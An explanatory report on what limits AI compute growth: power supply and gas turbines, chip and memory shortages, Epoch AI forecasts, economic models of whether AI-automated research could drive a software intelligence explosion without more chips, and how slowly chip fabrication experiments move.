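The main obstacle to getting gas turbines is the queue, not the price. In late 2025, Utility Dive reported one analyst's estimate of $2,500 per kilowatt for American turbine orders. An AI data centre costs $40,000 to $50,000 per kilowatt, including its chips, so turbines at that price would add only 6–11% to the cost, even with the spare generators. If AI companies reach 27 gigawatts of on-site gas by 2030 and install 70% extra, they will need 46 gigawatts of generators, less than a fifth of what the factories could make in four years at their present capacity. But other customers, many of them utilities, already hold most of the places in the queue, so a data centre that pays for an earlier place delays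 someone else.

A data centre can also get connected sooner by agreeing to use less power when the grid is under strain. Grids must be able to meet the year's highest demand, so they have spare capacity the rest of the time. Ostrovsky reports that if American data centres cut their annual consumption by 0.25%, all of it at peak times, the grid could serve another 76 gigawatts with its existing capacity. That equals about 22 hours of complete shutdown a year, though operators would spread the cut over more hours of partial shutdown. Nvidia has demonstrated a system that reduces a site's consumption by 25% at peak times without interrupting critical work, according to S&P Global. Ostrovsky cautions that data centres would already be doing this if it were easy.

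Companies can also spread a training run over several sites, as Google reportedly did for its Gemini Ultra model. This gets around the limits of any one local grid, though the total power needed stays the same. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* describes a design for a 10-gigawatt run across a dozen sites linked by fibre-optic cable, but forecasts that developers will build multi-gigawatt sites first. Small nuclear reactors will come too late to help much this decade. By the end of 2025, data-centre companies had signed agreements, mostly conditional, for 45 gigawatts of these reactors, but the first will probably not open until around 2030.

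Local opposition is harder to overcome with engineering. Community action led developers to postpone four gigawatts of projects in the first quarter of 2026, according to McKinsey's *Powering AI*.

### The 2024 forecast for 2030

In 2024 Epoch AI asked how large a training run could be by 2030, and which shortage would limit its size. It measured size in FLOP, the number of individual calculations. Training GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

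| Limit | Expected supply by 2030 | Largest possible run, in FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 1–5 gigawatts | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across linked sites | 2–45 gigawatts | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 20–400 million H100-equivalents | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency | – | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

Tokens are the words and word fragments that a language model reads. The data estimate also includes images, video and sound. Latency limits training because the chips process a batch of data and update the model before they begin the next batch. Each of these steps takes some minimum time, so even unlimited chips could complete only a limited number of steps in a run of fixed length.

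The study concluded that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, 10,000 times GPT-4's, would probably be possible by 2030, with power limiting the size of runs first and chips second. It based its power estimate on Meta's Llama 3.1, which used 16,000 H100s and 27 megawatts. The 2030 run would require 5,000 times as much computation. But chips would be four times as efficient, simpler arithmetic would halve the energy needed, and the run would last three times as long, so it would need only about 200 times the power, or 6 gigawatts.

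The forecast for single sites has been fairly accurate so far. In November 2026 the largest AI data centre, which Amazon runs for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, had 1,037 megawatts of computing equipment, or about 1,200 megawatts including cooling. Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin should reach 2,263 megawatts of computing equipment in 2028.

The study was too cautious about power for the United States as a whole. It relied on growth forecasts from utilities and analysts, which left about 30 gigawatts for AI in the country by 2030. By the end of 2025 the world's AI chips already needed that much, and a large share of them were in the United States. Chips have also become about 40% more energy-efficient each year, while the study assumed 28%.

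Its account of chips was right for about two years. It expected packaging and high-bandwidth memory to be scarce and silicon wafers to be plentiful, with AI accelerators taking around a fifth of the most advanced ones. By 2026 AI's demand had made wafers scarce too. (The study did mention that this could happen.)

Nobody has yet tested the limits on data and latency, because recent frontier training runs use only around 10²⁶ FLOP, by Ostrovsky's figure. From that level in mid-2026, training runs would have to grow more than 5-fold a year to reach 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2030, slightly faster than they have grown since 2020. If the largest runs already use 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, growth of a little under 4-fold a year would be enough. The study's 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP run would occupy almost 20 million H100-equivalents, about as many as all companies had bought by the end of 2025. A leading developer may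 well own that many before 2030, but it would have to divert them from experiments and paying users for months.

### Longer waits and cautious investors

In 2025 Epoch AI argued that the growth of compute would soon slow, because larger projects take longer and investors want to see results before they pay for the next one. A company can rent $30 million worth of chips almost at once. Buying up to $1 billion worth takes about half a year, and a $3 billion data centre takes one to two years. Projects of $10 billion to $30 billion may need their own power plant and take two to three years. A $300 billion project requires the chip industry to build new fabs, which takes four to five years. On average, each tenfold increase in spending adds about a year.

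Investors are unlikely to pay for a thousandfold increase all at once. Companies will probably build something ten times larger, sell the AI services it makes possible, and then decide whether to continue. As each stage takes longer, companies also wait longer for evidence about whether the next is worth building. When Epoch AI made this argument, OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of compute, and that amount was growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, it would reach a trillion dollars' worth around 2030, but Epoch AI expected the longer waits to delay this until around 2035.

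Builders could avoid the delay by ordering early, but they would risk building far too much. Suppose demand triples every year and a new plant takes three years to build. When the plant opens, demand will be 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 times what it is today, so the builder must order 27 times today's need before any of the extra customers have appeared. If demand only doubles each year, it will be 8 times today's level and 70% of the plant will stand idle. If construction took two years instead of three, the builder would have to order only 9 times today's need.

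Electricity suppliers take a financial risk when they build to meet forecast demand. In 1983 a public power company in Washington state announced that it could not repay $2.25 billion in bonds, after a forecast of electricity demand proved wrong. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why data center growth forecasts are essential to mitigating their impact* (2026) describes this as the largest public bond failure in American history at the time. Forecasting demand is no easier today. In Texas, requests to connect data centres and other large users rose from 63 gigawatts in December 2024 to over 230 in January 2026, although the state's demand has never exceeded 85 gigawatts. Developers will build only some of these projects, and the grid operator cannot tell which. One way to protect suppliers is a "take-or-pay" contract, which requires the customer to pay for power whether or not it uses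 it.

Turbine makers have also been cautious about expanding. In late 2025 GE Vernova saw no reason to make more than 20 gigawatts of turbines a year. Nine months later it was planning for 30, but an analyst quoted by EUCI said that the expansion depended on firm orders. Siemens Energy executives now think high demand could last until 2035 (Penrod, 2026, *Elevated demand for gas turbines could persist through 2035*), which should make new factories easier to justify.

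AI companies have not had the slowdown that Epoch AI predicted. Epoch AI found that the computing capacity of the largest single site doubled every seven months between August 2024 and June 2026, and OpenAI's spending on compute now triples each year. The largest cloud companies and their newer rivals planned to raise capital spending by 75% in 2026, to $715 billion. They are borrowing more to pay for it, but Epoch AI concluded from a study of Anthropic's finances that money was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle.

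Growth in the record for power capacity at a single site may be starting to slow. The record has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. It would rise from 1,037 megawatts at New Carlisle in November 2026 to 2,263 megawatts at Fairwater in the spring of 2028, which is a doubling time of about 16 months. This is weak evidence, because Epoch AI counts a planned site only once construction has begun, and a company that starts building in early 2027 could still overtake Fairwater.

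Epoch AI also acknowledged that companies might shorten the waits, as xAI did in Memphis. Developers can apply for permits before they have the money, and a government could pay for a crash programme. Epoch AI accepted that waits might lengthen only half as fast as it expected, but still thought a slowdown likely. So far, caution has come mainly from the suppliers of chips, turbines and grid connections, whose factories and power lines take the longest to build and last for decades. AI companies will be affected later, when they try to buy more than the suppliers prepared for.

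### Power or chips?

Nvidia's Jensen Huang has called AI a power-limited industry, and Google's Sundar Pichai agrees. Knowledge Problem's *Booming AI Demand Collides With the Grid* reports that when an interviewer asked OpenAI's Sam Altman what would do most to speed up the supply of compute, he answered "Electrons". S&P Global thinks power is becoming the binding constraint. NYU DRI calls power hardware the bottleneck and reports that nearly half of the 12 gigawatts of data centres planned in the United States for 2026 face delay or cancellation.

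TSMC's C.C. Wei disagrees, as the last section described, and so does Epoch AI, which argued in December 2025 that power was less of a bottleneck than most people believed. Its main reason is that electricity costs little compared with chips, so companies that can pay for the chips can also pay for expensive power. Spencer and Singh describe shortages of both power and chips, but the firmest limit they give is for chips, where analysts estimate that high-bandwidth memory production can support at most about 25 gigawatts of new AI servers a year through 2027.

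Memory makers' stocks fell from almost four months' worth in late 2024 to about three weeks' in late 2025, and memory prices rose roughly tenfold by early 2026. If companies had more chips than they could power, chips would have piled up and suppliers would have had to cut their prices. Between a fifth and two-fifths of the computing power sold by the end of 2025 was not yet running. But the total sold to date had tripled in a year, so an average delay of two and a half to five and a half months between sale and use would explain the whole gap. Shipping and installation could account for much of that delay without any shortage of power.

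The delays that NYU DRI reports are real, but they don't necessarily leave chips idle, because the owner can often install them at another site. In 2025 the IEA estimated that grid constraints could delay about a fifth of the data-centre capacity planned worldwide by 2030. Chips are therefore probably a tighter limit than power in late 2026. Power mostly determines where companies build, how much extra they pay and, at some sites, how long they wait.

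A slowdown in chip supply would also slow the growth in demand for power. Sales of AI computing power now grow 2.5-fold a year and chips become 1.4 times as energy-efficient, so the power needed for each year's new chips grows about 1.8-fold. If sales growth falls to the 1.7-fold that ASML's plans allow, growth in the power needed falls to 1.2-fold. Utilities and turbine makers could come much closer to matching that rate.

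Power could replace chips as the tighter limit around 2030. The fabs TSMC is now building should add significantly to chip output in 2028 and 2029, and the new accelerators will need power straight away. Turbines ordered from GE Vernova in those years will be due for delivery in 2031 or later, and many of the grid connections that developers request today will still be years from completion. Companies that want to run the new chips on time have to commit to power now, before they know how many chips they will get.

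## Can better software make up for a fixed stock of chips?

In the first section's worked example, compute grew 4-fold a year and software efficiency 3-fold, so effective compute grew 12-fold. If AI companies had to make do with the chips they already own, software would have to improve 12-fold a year to keep up that growth. That would mean fitting about 2.3 years of software progress at the old rate into each year. AI systems that do AI research might achieve that, and some researchers expect them to go much further. But AI research also needs chips for its experiments, and nobody has a good measurement of how far extra thinking can replace those experiments.

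### How AI could speed up its own improvement

The argument for a software-only intelligence explosion rests on the software loop from the first section, with AI systems doing all the research. Each improvement they find lets the company run more of them, or smarter ones, on the same chips.

Improvements also get harder to find, but the loop would still speed up at Forethought's central estimate, in which software efficiency doubles 1.2 times for each doubling of total research effort. One doubling of effort makes software 2.3 times as efficient, so the company can run 2.3 times as many AI researchers. Each further doubling of effort takes twice as much work as the last, but the larger workforce finishes it in 13% less time. If efficiency doubled only 0.8 times, the workforce would grow 1.7-fold and each doubling of effort would take 15% longer than the last, so the acceleration would die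 out.

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, concluded from data on past progress that the feedback could overcome the growing difficulty. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden estimated about a 60% chance that the feedback would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years into less than one.

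### Why research needs chips

Researchers have to test their ideas, because theory rarely predicts what a change will do to a large model. Epoch AI notes that Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has said that many ideas look good in small models and fail in large ones. Other ideas only work at large scale. Training GPT-2 to reason step by step, for example, would probably have been a waste of time. A company with a million AI researchers and a fixed stock of chips could have far more ideas than it can test.

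Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, put research compute and research labour into one growth equation:

$$\dot A=\theta A^{\phi}\,F(K_{\text{res}},L)^{\lambda},\qquad L=H+\frac{A\,K_{\text{inf}}}{c}$$

A is the quality of a company's algorithms, Ȧ is its rate of increase, and θ is a constant. F combines research compute, K_res, with research labour, L, using the formula with σ from the first section. The exponent λ is at most 1 and allows for researchers who duplicate each other's work. The exponent φ describes how hard ideas are to find, and when it is below 1, each proportional gain takes more effort than the last. L is the number of human researchers, H, plus the number of AI researchers. The number of AI researchers is the compute that runs them, K_inf, multiplied by A and divided by c, the compute that one AI researcher needs.

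With chips and human staff fixed, algorithms improve at an ever-increasing rate only under these conditions, where γ is the weight on compute in F:

| Elasticity of substitution | Condition for explosive growth |
|---|---|
| σ below 1 | φ > 1 |
| σ equal to 1 | φ + (1 − γ)λ > 1 |
| σ above 1 | φ + λ > 1 |

When σ is below 1, the fixed research compute caps F, however many AI researchers the company runs. Growth can then keep accelerating only if ideas become easier to find over time. If they did, human researchers alone would eventually cause an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible. When σ is above 1, F has no cap, and each doubling of research effort must more than double software efficiency for growth to keep accelerating. F has no cap at σ = 1 either, but the fixed compute makes extra labour less effective. If compute and labour have equal weight, each doubling of total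 research effort must more than quadruple software efficiency.

All three conditions assume that better algorithms reduce the compute needed to run AI researchers but not the compute needed for experiments. If the compute needed per experiment fell at the same rate, compute and labour would in effect grow together, and φ + λ > 1 would be enough whatever the value of σ. Much therefore depends on whether researchers can learn what they need from experiments that use less and less compute, or whether experiments must stay close in size to the largest training runs.

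### What AI companies' choices reveal

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the way AI companies changed their mix of staff and compute as prices changed. If a company minimises its costs, then

$$\ln\frac{K_{\text{res}}}{H}=\sigma\ln\frac{w}{r}+\text{constant}$$

where w is the wage of a researcher and r the price of compute. Suppose wages double relative to the price of compute. A company that responds by using four times as much compute per researcher has a σ of 2, and one that uses only 1.4 times as much has a σ of 0.5.

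The data consist of 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. The headcounts come from the business database PitchBook and include staff who do no research. The wages come from company accounts, job adverts and salary websites. Whitfill and Wu based the price of compute on rental rates for the chips each company was probably using.

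Measuring research compute as the raw amount of calculation gives an estimate for σ of 2.58 (standard error 0.34), which would make compute and labour strong substitutes.

Whitfill and Wu then measured research compute by the number of experiments it could run at the scale of a company's largest training runs. They divided research compute by training compute and multiplied the result by a factor for what researchers can learn from smaller runs. If a run a thousandth of the size is just as informative, the factor is 1,000. On this measure σ is −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, extra researchers would achieve nothing without extra experiments.

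The two results differ because they use different prices for compute. In both, compute took a growing share of the companies' spending. One result uses the price of a unit of calculation, which fell sharply relative to wages, so the growing share suggests that companies were replacing labour with compute. The other uses the price of a frontier-scale experiment, which rose relative to wages because training runs grew so fast. Companies that spent a growing share on compute even as its price rose probably could not replace it with labour.

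| Sample or method | σ, plain compute | σ, frontier-scale experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different compute price | 0.89 | −0.13 |

Whitfill and Wu describe the results of all these checks as qualitatively similar, but a σ of 0.89 is below 1, which would make even plain compute and labour weak complements. The price of compute matters this much because rental rates may understate how far the cost of research has fallen. If better software also made experiments cheaper, the price companies faced fell more steeply than rental rates did, and the same shift towards compute implies a lower σ.

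A bigger weakness is that Whitfill and Wu had almost no data on research compute. They assumed that every company spent a third as much on research compute as on training in every year, based on a report in The Information about OpenAI's spending in 2024. The estimate of 2.58 therefore reflects the growth of training compute. If research took a shrinking share of compute over the decade, the true figure is lower.

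The fixed ratio is a bigger problem for the other estimate. It makes research compute divided by training compute the same for every company and year, so the data show no variation in the number of experiments, which is the input whose scarcity is in question. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this estimate "could be badly wrong".

They do give a reason to doubt the plain-compute version. If it were correct, adding training compute to the regression as a control should not have changed σ, but σ changed a lot. This test is also weak, because they set research compute at a third of training compute. Training compute was therefore already part of the quantity they were trying to explain, and adding it could have changed the result even if the plain-compute version were true. The study doesn't settle whether σ is above or below 1.

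### How high is the ceiling?

Even if σ is below 1, the ceiling could be too high to matter much. In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson calculates its height using the exponent ρ = (σ − 1)/σ. His example takes ρ = −0.2, which corresponds to σ = 0.83, and gives compute and labour equal weight. If research compute stays at 1 and labour starts at 1, the speed of software progress, relative to today's, is

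$$Y=\left(0.5+0.5\,L^{-0.2}\right)^{-5}$$

As L grows without limit, the term containing it shrinks to zero and Y approaches 0.5⁻⁵ = 32, so an unlimited supply of brilliant AI researchers would make software progress at most 32 times as fast.

The same formula gives the speeds for other values of ρ and for smaller increases in labour:

| ρ | σ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times | 100,000 times | Ceiling |
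|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 316 | None |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 3.0 | 18 | 66 | 1,024 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 20 | 32 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.5 | 5.7 |
| −1 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |

Software has to progress 2.3 times as fast to make up for the missing chips. Ten times as much labour would initially be enough if ρ is −0.4 or higher, but no amount of labour would be enough if ρ is −1. Labour would then have to keep growing to maintain that pace as ideas became harder to find.

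Forethought defines an explosion as at least a 100,000-fold rise in effective compute within a year, without new hardware. That would take five years if software improved 10-fold a year and ten and a half if it improved 3-fold, so progress would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times as fast as it is now. A 32-fold ceiling on the speed-up would allow this, but a 5.7-fold ceiling would allow only the low end of that range, even before accounting for ideas getting harder to find.

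Estimates of ρ from other parts of the economy range from −1.2 to −0.15, which implies ceilings between about 2 and 100. The economists Oberfield and Raval put σ at 0.7 for labour and capital in American manufacturing, close to the −0.4 row of the table. Forethought doubts that such estimates apply to AI research. In the data behind them, the ratio of labour to capital typically varied by about a factor of two, while an intelligence explosion would raise it by many factors of ten. The estimates also describe what happens when a firm hires more workers, not smarter or faster ones. Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo surveyed eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that AI would progress 6 times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best.

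Estimates of σ also tend to be higher over longer periods. The economist Chad Jones has suggested that firms need time to invent ways to use an abundant input well. AI researchers who think quickly might reorganise a company's research within days or weeks. They could design better experiments, stop unpromising ones early, run smaller ones and speed up all the software they use. For these reasons, Davidson finds a ceiling below 10 implausible. He accepts that a sceptic could disagree. There is no direct evidence either way, because no company has had a thousand times more research labour than its chips could support.

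Another reply is that researchers need experiments rather than compute itself, and better algorithms let them run each experiment with less compute. The sceptic can answer that only experiments near the size of the largest training runs count, and a fixed stock of chips can run only a fixed number of those. Forethought points out that the number of such experiments the world can run has fallen over the past ten years, because training runs have grown faster than the total supply of AI compute, yet software progress did not slow down. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a company that expands its research and training budgets together can still run as many experiments at a thousandth of the frontier scale as before, even if the world as a whole can run fewer.

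AI could also improve through better training data, better tools for existing models, or other routes, and an intelligence explosion needs only one route that uses little compute. But most of the progress would have to come from that route, and its easy gains could run out.

Davidson concludes that ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0, and gives an explosion a 10–40% chance. He also argues that the difference between these two values hardly matters until labour has grown about 100,000-fold. Based on the table, it seems to matter sooner. With a thousand times the labour, software progresses 32 times as fast if ρ is 0 but only 10 times as fast if it is −0.2.

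### Gains that need larger training runs

A fixed stock of chips also limits the size of training runs, and some innovations help only when the runs are large. The first section described experiments in which the transformer's advantage over the older LSTM grew with scale. For a run of 10²³ FLOP, the extrapolated total gain from the LSTM to a modern transformer is more than 20,000-fold. Most of that gain comes from the transformer itself and from a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Companies benefited more from both changes each time they trained a larger model. Epoch AI points out that forecasts of an explosion have credited researchers with these gains, when much of the credit should go to the growth of training compute.

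If 88% of past software progress depended on scale, as those experiments suggest, software that had been improving 3-fold a year would improve only 1.14-fold a year once training runs stopped growing. Researchers would have to speed up progress 8-fold to get back to 3-fold a year, and about 19-fold to make up for the missing chips as well. In Davidson's formula, a 19-fold speed-up would take about 360 times as much research labour if ρ is 0, and almost 60,000 times as much if ρ is −0.2.

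This is close to a worst case. A new idea that works well at large scale would help immediately, because companies already have the chips for large training runs. Better data may also account for much of recent progress, and its benefits depend less clearly on scale. DistilBERT, a small language model trained to imitate a larger one called BERT, kept 97% of BERT's ability with 3% of its training compute. Imitation cannot take a model beyond the best existing one, but it reduces the compute needed to run AIs that do research. To make those AIs smarter without larger training runs, companies would need another method, perhaps better tasks for models to practice on.

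The Epoch AI researcher's best guess is that software improves 10-fold a year. That is well above the 3-fold some forecasts of an explosion assumed, which makes an explosion more likely. But after also accounting for the dependence on scale, he considers an explosion less likely than he did before. He gives about a 15% chance of a 100,000-fold improvement in software within a year, which is near the bottom of Davidson's range.

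### Efficiency and capability

Tadepalli's October 2026 model, introduced in the first section, separates two kinds of software progress. Efficiency is the amount of research a unit of compute can do on tasks AI has already mastered, and capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. Models that merge the two imply that enough first-year computer science students could do better research than the inventor of GPT.

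An explosion needs both efficiency and capability to improve. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people hold back the rest. If only capability improves, the company has to spread the same amount of AI labour over more tasks.

Tadepalli estimates that AI has become 2.5 times as efficient each year while research staff at leading companies have grown 2.4-fold. Each doubling of research effort has therefore doubled efficiency 1.07 times, barely above the 1 required for an explosion. The equivalent figure for capability is 3.45, based on the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete, which has doubled every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli estimates that each of those doublings automates about 60% of the research work still done by people.

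These numbers are uncertain, so Tadepalli drew 200,000 combinations of plausible values. Both figures were above 1 in 49% of the combinations, which Tadepalli cautions is not the probability of an explosion. The results are clearer about efficiency, which was the tighter limit in 80% of the combinations. Uncertainty about how fast efficiency improves accounts for 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs.

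The model counts only the chips that run AI researchers and leaves out compute for experiments, as Tadepalli says. This probably makes an explosion look more likely than it is, because companies' research compute grew along with their staff, and some of the efficiency gains must have come from the extra experiments.

As a rough calculation, suppose research compute grew 4-fold a year, σ is 1, and compute and labour have equal weight. Research effort would then have grown 3.1-fold a year instead of 2.4-fold, and each doubling of it would have doubled efficiency only 0.82 times. With the chips fixed, only the labour half of research effort can grow, which halves the figure to 0.41, far too low for an explosion. But if software has improved 10-fold a year, as Epoch AI's researcher believes, the same calculation gives 1.02. An explosion is therefore possible even when experiments need compute,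 but only if software progress is near the top of the range of estimates.

### Companies where AI does much of the research

AI companies have begun to add research labour much faster than they can hire people. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), its research staff used 3.1 workdays of AI agents' time for every workday of their own by mid-August 2026, compared with less than one before June. People still had to step in during more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but OpenAI's compute had also grown, so it is unclear how much of the increase came from extra labour. OpenAI calls compute a "gating factor" that may matter more as other bottlenecks ease.

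OpenAI also reports that security concerns forced it to restrict work on its new Astra model on 7 August. In the following week, the compute researchers used for one kind of training on Astra-class models fell by 59%. Work on other models quickly took up about 85% of the freed compute. Researchers evidently had other experiments waiting, as one would expect if compute were scarce. Estimating σ would require knowing how valuable those experiments were, which nobody has reported.

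At Anthropic, people also seem to be holding research back. By May 2026, Claude models were writing more than 80% of the code the company added to its products and systems, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Human review of that code became a new bottleneck, and staff had more ideas than they could pursue. Anthropic expects compute and better algorithms to set the pace entirely once AI can do the research without people. Campbell (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* that Claude was leading 26% of the company's research and development work by September.

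In one Anthropic project, human researchers and Claude agents each worked on how a weaker AI model could supervise the training of a stronger one. Two humans spent a week on the problem and closed 23% of the performance gap between a model trained with poor supervision and one trained on correct answers. A team of Claude agents closed 97% of the gap in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of compute. But the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells, and people who expect a compute bottleneck predict this kind of failure.

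It is also unclear how much faster labour speeds up AI progress as a whole. In March 2026 the median estimate among 130 Anthropic research staff was that AI made them about 4 times as productive, which Anthropic considers somewhat too high. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research guesses that researchers would have to work 5 times as fast to double the pace of overall progress. It puts the required speedup at about 8 times in the model of the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, and at about 40 times by Anthropic's reckoning. If the staff's median estimate were right, Anthropic would already have been close to doubling its pace by Redwood's guess, but far from it by its own.

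AP (2026) reported in November that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, citing METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, had wide access to the company. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and much of it had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic's spending on compute has also been rising about 4-fold a year, so even an exact measurement of the speed-up would not be enough to estimate σ without a way to separate the effect of more AI labour from that of more chips.

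### How to measure σ

Whitfill and Wu plan to run randomised trials. An AI company could give its research teams the same problem but different amounts of compute and AI labour, chosen at random, and measure how much each team improves a model. The amounts would have to differ enormously. With ten times the labour, progress is 3.2 times as fast if ρ is 0 and 2.4 times as fast if ρ is −0.4, and one team's lucky idea could hide that difference. With a thousand times the labour, progress is 32 times as fast if ρ is 0 and 4.9 times as fast if ρ is −0.4.

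A company could cut a research team's compute to a thousandth of its normal level. This would produce the same ratio of labour to compute as giving the team a thousand times its normal labour, which few companies could do. The team's research output would fall to about 3% of the original if ρ, which measures how easily labour and compute substitute for each other, is 0, and to 0.5% if ρ is −0.4. The company would also need to cut both labour and compute for other teams, to measure how much output falls simply because a team is smaller.

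The company would also have to retest the teams' best ideas in training runs close to the largest it can run. If the ideas that work best in small runs also work best in large ones, researchers can replace big experiments with small ones, and Whitfill and Wu's plain-compute measure is the better guide. If the ranking changes with scale, the number of frontier-scale experiments matters more. For the same reason, Epoch AI would like to see the comparison of old and new model designs repeated with more compute. These tests are expensive, and only a handful of companies have enough chips to run them.

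Better records of how AI companies divide their compute would cost much less. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies disclose this division, and includes a snapshot of Anthropic's own figures. If other companies released their figures, including those for past years, Whitfill and Wu could replace their fixed ratio with real data.

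A trial today would measure σ for research that people still direct. If Jones is right that firms learn to use an abundant input, σ should rise as AI systems take over and reorganise the work. Companies would then have to repeat the trial with each new generation of models.

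## How much do laboratory experiments slow research?

The last section treated the stock of chips as fixed, but chips also improve. To improve them, engineers have to try new materials and processes on real silicon wafers, which take months to pass through a fab. Biologists also have to wait for cells, animals and patients. If AI did all the thinking instantly and nothing else changed, such research might go two or three times as fast. It could go about ten times as fast if AI also reduced the number of experiments and laboratories ran each one without delays. A hundredfold speed-up looks unlikely in research that requires many experiments, each depending on the result of the one before.

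### Trying out new chips on wafers

An advanced chip takes 600 to 1,000 or more manufacturing steps. Semiconductor Engineering's *Battling Fab Cycle Times*, written when 7-nanometre chips were new, reports that fabs took an average of 1 to 1.5 days per patterned layer and a 7-nanometre chip would have 80 to 85 layers. *Between Spark and Silicon* (Wang, 2026) cites 2021 industry figures of 14 to 20 weeks to make an advanced chip. For newer 2-nanometre chips, *Rapidus bets on ultra-fast cycle time at 2nm* (van Gerven, 2025) gives a typical time of 120 days, but Kazunari Ishimaru of Rapidus, a Japanese company that hopes to make chips much faster, puts it at nearly six months.

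Engineers who develop a new process have to repeat this sequence several times. Shang-Yi Chiang, who led research at TSMC from 1997, says in the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Shang-Yi Chiang* (2022) that his engineers simulated a design, ran a group of wafers with small variations, measured the results, made changes and started again. Around 2000, a new generation of chips took about six of these learning cycles. The engineers also used "short loops", which test part of the process without running all of it.

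At 120 days each, six cycles would take about two years. This is a rough figure, because today's processes may need more cycles and research wafers can go to the front of the queue. Measurement delays add more time. Chip History's *Faster learning cycles* describes companies that centralised or outsourced their analysis to save money, and then waited one to two weeks for results that used to arrive within a day. Losing 13 days in each of six cycles would add about eleven weeks.

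Chiang shortened the cycles by running the research fab day and night. His competitors' research wafers moved for only eight hours a day, and they took two years to develop a generation that TSMC developed in one to one and a half. (He admits that the night shift was less productive.)

Some problems appear only after research has ended. For its 180-nanometre chips, TSMC adopted HSQ, an insulating material applied to the wafer as a liquid. HSQ passed every reliability test in research, but problems emerged once TSMC was making chips in large numbers. Engineers worked through Christmas and Chinese New Year to bring back the old material. Texas Instruments had the same trouble with HSQ. Two generations later, Chiang refused to use another insulator applied as a liquid, while a group led by IBM chose one and ran into reliability problems.

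Small tests can easily miss a fault that matters in mass production. If a fault affects one chip in 10,000, a team that tests 1,000 chips has about a 10% chance of seeing it, and would need to test about 30,000 for a 95% chance. A brilliant engineer might suspect the fault earlier, as Chiang did the second time, but Chiang's suspicion came from an experiment that had already gone wrong.

Companies that design a new chip for an existing process need fewer passes through the fab. Ishimaru says such a chip takes about three years from concept to shipment. If AI did everything except fabrication instantly and the first version worked, the chip would be ready in six months, the time needed to make the wafers. But in a 2024 industry survey that Wang cites, only 14% of chip projects succeeded with their first silicon. A second pass would bring the total to a year, making the project three times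 as fast as it is now instead of six. Wang argues that avoiding these repeats may save more time than speeding up any single step. For example, Nvidia, TSMC and the design-software company Synopsys have made some of the calculations for lithography masks 40 to 60 times as fast, but the wafers still move through the fab at the same speed.

New materials take longest. They need 10 to 15 years to get from the laboratory to a commercial fab, according to the toolmaker Applied Materials, cited in Electronic Design's *Applied Materials to Build $4 Billion Lab Focused on New Process Tech* (2023). Much of this delay is organisational rather than physical. Companies have traditionally done the research in one place, developed the equipment in another and started pilot production in a third, and the handovers lose "years at a time", according to Applied Materials' *Accelerating AI innovation at the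 EPIC Center*. The company has built a $5 billion centre in California where chipmakers and toolmakers can do this work together. In 2023 it hoped to speed up development by 30%. If that means 30% less time, a new material would still take 7 to 10.5 years.

### When thinking takes no time

Suppose a research project takes ten years, with six years of thinking and four of experiments. If thinking becomes s times as fast and the experiments take 1/e of their former time, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

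$$\frac{1}{\dfrac{0.6}{s}+\dfrac{0.4}{e}}$$

If thinking took no time but the experiments stayed the same, the project would still take four years, so it would be only 2.5 times as fast. The table shows the effect of changing the experiments too. Its last row assumes that simulations take no time.

| Change to the experiments | Speed-up if thinking is 10 times as fast | Speed-up if thinking is instant |
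|---|---|---|
| None | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| Half as many rounds | 3.8 | 5 |
| Half as many rounds, each in half the time | 6.3 | 10 |
| Simulation replaces nine rounds in ten | 10 | 25 |

Once thinking is ten times as fast, speeding it up further gains little unless the experiments change. The extra thinking is more useful for deciding which experiments to run.

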